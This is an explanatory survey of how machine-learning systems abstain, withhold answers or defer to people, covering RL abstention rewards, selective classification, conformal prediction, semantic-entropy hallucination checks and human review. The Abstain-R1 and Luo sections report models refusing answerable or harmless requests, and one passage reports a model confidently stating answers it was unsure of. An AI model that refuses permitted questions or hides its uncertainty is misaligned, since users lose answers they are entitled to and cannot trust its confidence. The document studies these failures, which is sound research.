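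GracefulRL gave more correct answers at a given error rate than RLCR with a confidence threshold. However, this comparison may understate how well RLCR can perform, because the smaller of the two models trained with it stated only confidences of 0, 10 or 20 percent. The tests used the same five instructions as the training, so they do not show how a model would respond to a new instruction.

The 4-billion-parameter model's caution carried over from mathematics to other subjects. On *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues' collection of unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the instructions called for more caution. F1 is high only if a model abstains on most unanswerable questions and rarely on others. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.590.

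In one case, rewarding caution also increased success. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, giving it half the full reward when it avoided every mine but did not finish. It solved 77.4 percent of the puzzles and made a fatal error in 6.0 percent. A model rewarded only for solving puzzles solved 67.4 percent and made a fatal error in 17.0 percent. The researchers suggest that playing safely left the first model in positions from which it was easier to finish.

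### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A bare "I don't know" does not help a user fix a flawed question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A useful reply would point out that *y* is missing.

They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,600 example replies written by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning with the following rewards, plus a point for correct formatting.

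| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

A second small model judged the explanations by comparing them with a reference.

These rewards teach a model to recognize flawed questions, but they discourage it from saying "I don't know" to sound ones. On an answerable question, they deduct a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Even a model with no chance of answering correctly should abstain only if it estimates that the question is more likely than not to be flawed. The rewards also contain no confidence target that a user could change.

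The table compares Abstain-R1 with other versions of the same model on about 2,900 test questions.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
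| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The original model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, and Abstain-R1 reversed that pattern. Abstain-R1 also abstained on more unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which abstained on 52.2 percent. But adding five examples to the original model's prompt produced most of the improvement. The original model therefore already had much of the ability to recognize flawed questions, and the examples showed it how to respond to them.

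Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, since accuracy rose from 48.8 to 57.2 percent. But the version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5 percent, so learning to abstain appears to have lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

The improvement was smaller on two benchmarks that Liang and colleagues did not use in training. On Abstain-QA, the model abstained on 40.1 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0 percent, and refused 16.8 percent of answerable ones, up from 15.3 percent. On SelfAware, correct abstentions rose from 82.3 to 91.4 percent, but the researchers did not report how often the model refused answerable questions.

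### Excessive refusal

Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, Abstain-R1 abstained on 82.4 percent of unanswerable questions but also refused 36.2 percent of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1 percent, below that of the original model. A penalty of half a point reduced these false refusals to 22.8 percent, and a full point to 20.4 percent.

Fine-tuning on a larger set of example replies could not replace reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues tried it, the model abstained on 78.4 percent of unanswerable questions, but it refused 24.1 percent of answerable ones and got only 47.1 percent right. On unanswerable questions alone, both of these more cautious versions would have ranked above Abstain-R1.

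Training a model to refuse harmful requests can have a similar side effect. When Luo and colleagues repeated their rewriting experiment with such refusals, one safety score rose from 79.2 to 88.0 percent, but the score on XSTest, which they use to check for refusals of harmless requests, fell from 51.6 to 25.2 percent. They interpret the drop as excessive refusal. However, the score on another set of harmless requests improved, and rewriting the same examples to discourage refusal lowered the XSTest score by just as much.

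Developers of large commercial models face the same trade-off. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on safety and abilities, for each major model. Its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In its July card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more. Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's June card. Because the cards compare whole models, they cannot show which part of the training made the difference.

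Anthropic also found what it called a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. More knowledge would not necessarily fix these errors, because the model's replies did not express the uncertainty it already had.

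## Letting a second system or a person decide when to withhold an answer

If a model gives answers even when its confidence is low, its developers can add a separate selector that shows or withholds each answer. Researchers call this design selective prediction. Terven and colleagues, for example, trained a selector for trivia questions. A selector can be as simple as a threshold on softmax confidence, and engineers can change the selector without retraining the model.

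### Trading answers for accuracy

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible rule for withholding answers when a system has the correct probability of each class. The system should withhold an answer when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with withholding an answer. If an error is ten times as bad, the system should withhold any answer that is more than 10 percent likely to be wrong.

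Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rate of withheld answers. Answers with probabilities between 80 and 81 percent are wrong 19 to 20 percent of the time, so withholding 100 of them prevents about 20 errors. This calculation requires no labels, but the probabilities must be correct. They aren't when a cat-and-dog classifier gives an airplane a 98 percent probability of being a dog, since the correct probability is zero.

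In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) use the term "risk-coverage trade-off" for the relation between the share of inputs a classifier answers and its error rate on those answers. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier labels ten pictures with confidences of 99, 98, 96, 93, 90, 84, 75, 66, 60 and 55 percent. It gets three wrong: an airplane at 98 percent and two blurred animals at 66 and 55 percent.

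| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0% |
| 85% | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | 30% | 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% |

A threshold of 70 percent removes both blurred animals and halves the risk. Stricter thresholds remove only right answers and leave the airplane error in place, so the risk rises again. A perfect selector would withhold all three errors before any right answers.

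In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute this gap between real and perfect selectors to ambiguous data, classifiers that are too simple, poor ranking of answers, small test sets, and other factors, including distribution shift. Temperature scaling does little to improve the ranking. With two classes, dividing the logits by the same number never changes which of two pictures has the higher confidence, so the classifier in the table would make the same trade at different thresholds. With more classes the order can change, but usually only slightly.

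In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap, while ensembles of five networks narrowed it the most. The gap widened when Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the images more heavily and when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital system.

Engineers can also choose the error rate first and let an algorithm find the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, do this as follows:

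1. Run the trained classifier on held-out labeled pictures and sort them by confidence.
2. Pick a threshold and count the errors among the pictures above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with that count.
4. Raise the threshold if this upper limit exceeds the target, lower it otherwise, and repeat.

The upper limit allows for luck. Even if none of 1,000 accepted pictures were wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 0.7 percent, at 99.9 percent certainty. The table shows coverage on new pictures when the researchers required that level of certainty.

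| Maximum error rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | Not needed | 59.5% | 65.0% |

The error rates on the new pictures stayed below the limits in all of these cases. The networks are old, and better ones would give answers for more pictures at the same error rate. But even with a newer network, the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

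### Conformal prediction

Instead of withholding an answer, a system can return every label that remains plausible. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, builds such sets from the output of any classifier. The common "split" version, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes, has three steps:

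1. Give each of *n* held-out labeled pictures a score *s*, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate *α*. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let *q* be the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
3. For a new picture *x*, return every label whose score is at most *q*:

*C*(*x*) = {*y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*}

With 99 held-out pictures and a miss rate of 10 percent, *q* is the 90th smallest score. The set will then contain the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. Statisticians also call how often the set contains the correct label "coverage", but this is different from a selective classifier's coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers.

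The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out pictures and the new one is equally likely. The new picture's score for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, but a poor classifier will produce larger sets.

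The 90 percent is an average over inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90 percent for each individual input and still give useful sets. The labels might follow a different pattern at some rare input, and a sample of ordinary size would probably contain no example of that input.

The sets are also an unreliable sign of novelty. The table shows what the method would return for three pictures when *q* is 0.4, which admits labels with a probability of at least 60 percent, and when *q* is 0.7, which lowers the minimum to 30 percent.

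| Picture | "Dog" | "Cat" | Set if *q* is 0.4 | Set if *q* is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 95% | 5% | Dog | Dog |
| Dog and cat on a sofa | 50% | 50% | Empty | Dog, cat |
| Airplane | 98% | 2% | Dog | Dog |

The familiar but ambiguous picture gives an empty set or a full one, depending on *q*, but the airplane gets a single confident label either way. Scores based on softmax have this problem because they only compare classes with each other. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) instead estimates how typical a picture is of each class separately, and includes every class for which it is typical enough. The set doesn't have to include any class, so an airplane could give an empty one. This still depends on the features, and an airplane with dog-like features would be included in the dog class.

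*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested conformal sets on molecules, with a target of containing the correct label 90 percent of the time. Empty sets were no more common for molecules with an unfamiliar core structure, or scaffold. When the test molecules were a random sample, 2.6 percent of the sets were empty, compared with 2.3 percent when the test molecules had new scaffolds and the held-out molecules had familiar ones. In the new-scaffold test, the sets contained the correct label 94.5 percent of the time, although the guarantee no longer applied. In the random sample, they contained it 90.6 percent of the time overall but only 77.1 percent of the time for the less common of the two classes.

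These molecules all belonged to known classes. If airplanes start to arrive after engineers have collected the held-out pictures, exchangeability fails and so does the guarantee. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, show that the guarantee can fail even when exchangeability holds. Insects from a stream might arrive in random order, with new species always turning up at some rate. If *ν* is the chance that the next label is new, then:

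1 − *α* − *ν* ≤ chance that the set contains the correct label ≤ 1 − *ν*

If 20 percent of specimens belong to new species and *α* is 10 percent, the sets contain the correct label between 70 and 80 percent of the time, instead of the guaranteed 90. The figure cannot exceed 80 percent because the system has no labels for the new species.

Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a "joker", a label that stands for every class not yet seen. Their method tests whether a new input could belong to an unseen class and includes the joker if it can't rule this out. The test is related to Good and Turing's method, which Kalai and colleagues used for birthdays and which estimates the chance of encountering a new species from the number seen only once. It works because the rate at which new classes appeared in the past is informative about the future, but there is no such history for a sudden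 arrival of airplanes.

### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Some guarantees don't require new inputs to resemble old ones. They build on a strategy that El-Yaniv and Wiener analyzed for ordinary data: answer only when every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. Suppose a system separates cats from dogs by weight, and the heaviest cat in its training examples weighs 5 kilograms while the lightest dog weighs 7. If the true rule is a single cutoff, it lies between 5 and 7 kilograms, so the system can safely label animals outside that range and must abstain on those inside it.

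El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other error-free strategy can answer more inputs. When the number of possible rules is finite, the share of inputs on which the system abstains shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. When the possible rules are flat boundaries in many dimensions, there are infinitely many of them, and El-Yaniv and Wiener found a source of inputs for which the system can avoid all errors only by abstaining every time.

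The strategy also assumes that one of the candidate rules is always right. A 40,000-kilogram airplane is above every possible cutoff, so every rule labels it "dog".

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) extends the idea to inputs that arrive one at a time, in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. With high probability, the learner must never give an inaccurate answer. It may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and each time it receives information about the correct answer.

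In one example, a bar has 10 regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight without knowing who these two are, which leaves 90 possible pairs. It makes a prediction only if every pair it hasn't ruled out implies the same outcome. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees what happens and rules out at least one pair, so it gives that reply at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for every group could give it 1,024 times.

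For other problems, avoiding mistakes can require an enormous number of abstentions. Suppose the answer is yes only if certain features, out of a known list, are all present. With *n* features, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may need to abstain on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions. Li, Littman and Walsh also assume that the true rule is among the candidates. If it isn't, the limit on abstentions should still hold, but the answers may be wrong.

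Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, replace feedback with a batch of unlabeled test inputs. An adversary may choose these inputs with full knowledge of the classifier. The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled examples.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with it on those examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no rule disagrees on a large share of what remains.

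The true rule fits the training examples, so if the classifier were wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the search would find a rule that disagrees with it there. The guarantee for test inputs from an arbitrary source depends on:

*ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*) / *n*

Here *d* measures how flexible the set of possible rules is, *n* is the number of training examples and the equal number of test inputs, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. The method answers wrongly on at most 2*ε* of inputs from the test source and abstains on at most *ε* of inputs from the training source. With *d* at 10, *δ* at 1 percent and a million examples, *ε* is 3.4 percent. With 10,000 examples, *ε* is 29 percent and the limit on wrong answers is 57 percent, which is too high to be of much use. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general.

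The abstention rate on the test inputs can reach *ε* plus the statistical distance between the two sources. That distance is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, in which case the method may abstain on every test input.

The researchers trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters and tested them on a mixture of lowercase and capital letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8 percent on this mixture and rejected 46 percent of it, but it also rejected 21 percent of ordinary lowercase letters. In another test, an adversary submitted thousands of nearly identical copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet failed on these because it judges each input separately, and each copy looked ordinary. A simple version of the new method, which trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, had low error and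 few needless rejections in both tests.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on each abstention instead. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*, their method has an expected cost per input of at most:

*c* × statistical distance + 2*d* log₂(3*n*) / *n*

It chooses where to abstain by minimizing the worst cost that any rule compatible with the training data could produce. Suppose *c* is 0.1, *d* is 10, *n* is 100,000 and 10 percent of the test inputs come from a region that the training data missed. The limit is then 0.01 + 0.004, or 0.014 per input, which is almost as good as knowing where the missed region is and abstaining there.

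Both methods require the rule that assigns labels to stay the same, so their guarantees cover only some unfamiliar inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained before 2019 to tell normal from abnormal lung scans. A scan showing COVID-19 is unfamiliar, but "abnormal" is still the right label, so the guarantee can apply. It could not apply to a system that has to name the disease from a list that doesn't include COVID-19.

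### Checking a language model's answers

A selector for a language model can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy (2024) measures how much the answers differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation:

1. Sample *K* answers to the question.
2. Use another model to check which answers imply each other, and group those that do. "July 3" and "the third of July" belong in one group.
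3. Let *p*ₖ be the share of answers in group *k*, and calculate *H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …).
4. Divide *H* by log *K*, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which form three groups and get the maximum score of 1. Ten answers that split into groups of six, three and one get 0.39. Ten identical answers get 0, whether they are right or wrong.

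Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, so a model that repeats the same error looks certain. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the question set SQuAD and found that for about 12 percent of its hallucinations, all ten sampled answers were identical. No threshold on semantic entropy could catch these without also rejecting every right answer the model repeats ten times. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that more of their errors can be detected. The 12 percent comes from one small model and is not an estimate for current chatbots.

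Checking longer texts claim by claim leaves the same problem. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares each claim with 25 other responses from the same model and sorts those responses by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The paper points out that this score depends only on the model's own distribution of responses, as does SelfCheck, a related method that looks for inconsistencies. More samples would give a more precise estimate of that distribution but no outside evidence about the claim.

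Rewording the question can expose some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from errors that recur however the question is worded. If an error disappears, the model could produce the right answer without new information. Agreement between the answers would be misleading when the error recurs.

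Probes avoid repeated sampling by reading the model's internal activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy, and newer ones that check long answers. But a probe trained to reproduce semantic entropy is likely to miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses. Detectors also did poorly in Cheang and colleagues' tests when a wrong answer was strongly associated with the name in the question.

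Retrieval, which means looking up documents and comparing the answer with them, brings in outside evidence that can contradict an error the model repeats consistently. But in Fan and colleagues' tests, models with web search still made many claims that their sources didn't support. Retrieval also can't settle a question about an event so recent that nobody has published reliable information about it.

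### Referring doubtful cases to people

When a system withholds an answer, someone usually has to handle the case. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that human experts should handle rejected medical cases, and their ImageNet results indicate how many cases that could be. The table applies those results to 10,000 pictures, assuming that a person needs 30 seconds for each rejected one.

| Maximum error rate | Pictures referred | Wrong answers shown | Time for review |
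|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 386 | 2,356 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 3,498 | 642 | 29 hours |
| 2% | 7,415 | 42 | 62 hours |

Tightening the limit produces more false alarms, which are referrals of pictures the classifier had labeled correctly. Lowering it from 25 to 10 percent adds 3,112 referrals and removes 1,714 wrong answers, so 45 percent of the added referrals are false alarms. Lowering it from 10 to 2 percent adds 3,917 referrals and removes only about 600 wrong answers, so 85 percent are false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, as in Chow's rule.

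Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system can harm some groups by abstaining more often on their cases. They also warn that abstention can give designers an excuse not to collect representative data.

A threshold on the system's confidence ignores how good the person is. In an approach called learning to defer, engineers train the selector to estimate that too. It should refer a case when:

system's chance of error × cost of an error > person's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of the referral

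Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 and a referral to a person carries a penalty of 1. The system is 70 percent likely to be right about each of two pictures, one blurred and one of a rare breed, so a confidence threshold would treat them alike. Answering has an expected penalty of 3 for either picture. If a person would be right about the blurred picture 65 percent of the time, referring it has an expected penalty of 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, so the system should answer. If the person would be right about the rare breed 95 percent of the time, referring it has an expected penalty of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the system should defer.

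To learn such a rule, the selector needs records of how well people handled similar cases. No such records exist for a truly novel input, and the estimate of the system's own chance of error is likely to be wrong too. If the system labels the airplane "dog" with 98 percent confidence and the selector accepts that answer, the case never reaches a person who could correct the mistake.

A person watching everything could in principle catch such cases, but only by staying attentive. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe had an operator for this purpose, but she was looking at her phone before the crash. One crash doesn't show how often supervisors miss errors. Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error that looks well supported, such as a claim that cites a real paper that doesn't back it up.

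Checking a random sample of accepted answers takes much less work than checking all of them. If 1 percent are confident errors, a reviewer who examines 300 has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The sample would reveal the problem but leave most of the errors uncorrected.

Reviewing inputs in groups may reveal more than reviewing them one at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues note that each new COVID-19 scan might have looked normal to a classifier, while a cluster of similar scans would have been suspicious. Their method can run on a day's inputs after the system has answered and flag such a cluster for inspection. That would be too late for the first patients' diagnoses, but it could help doctors recognize a new disease.
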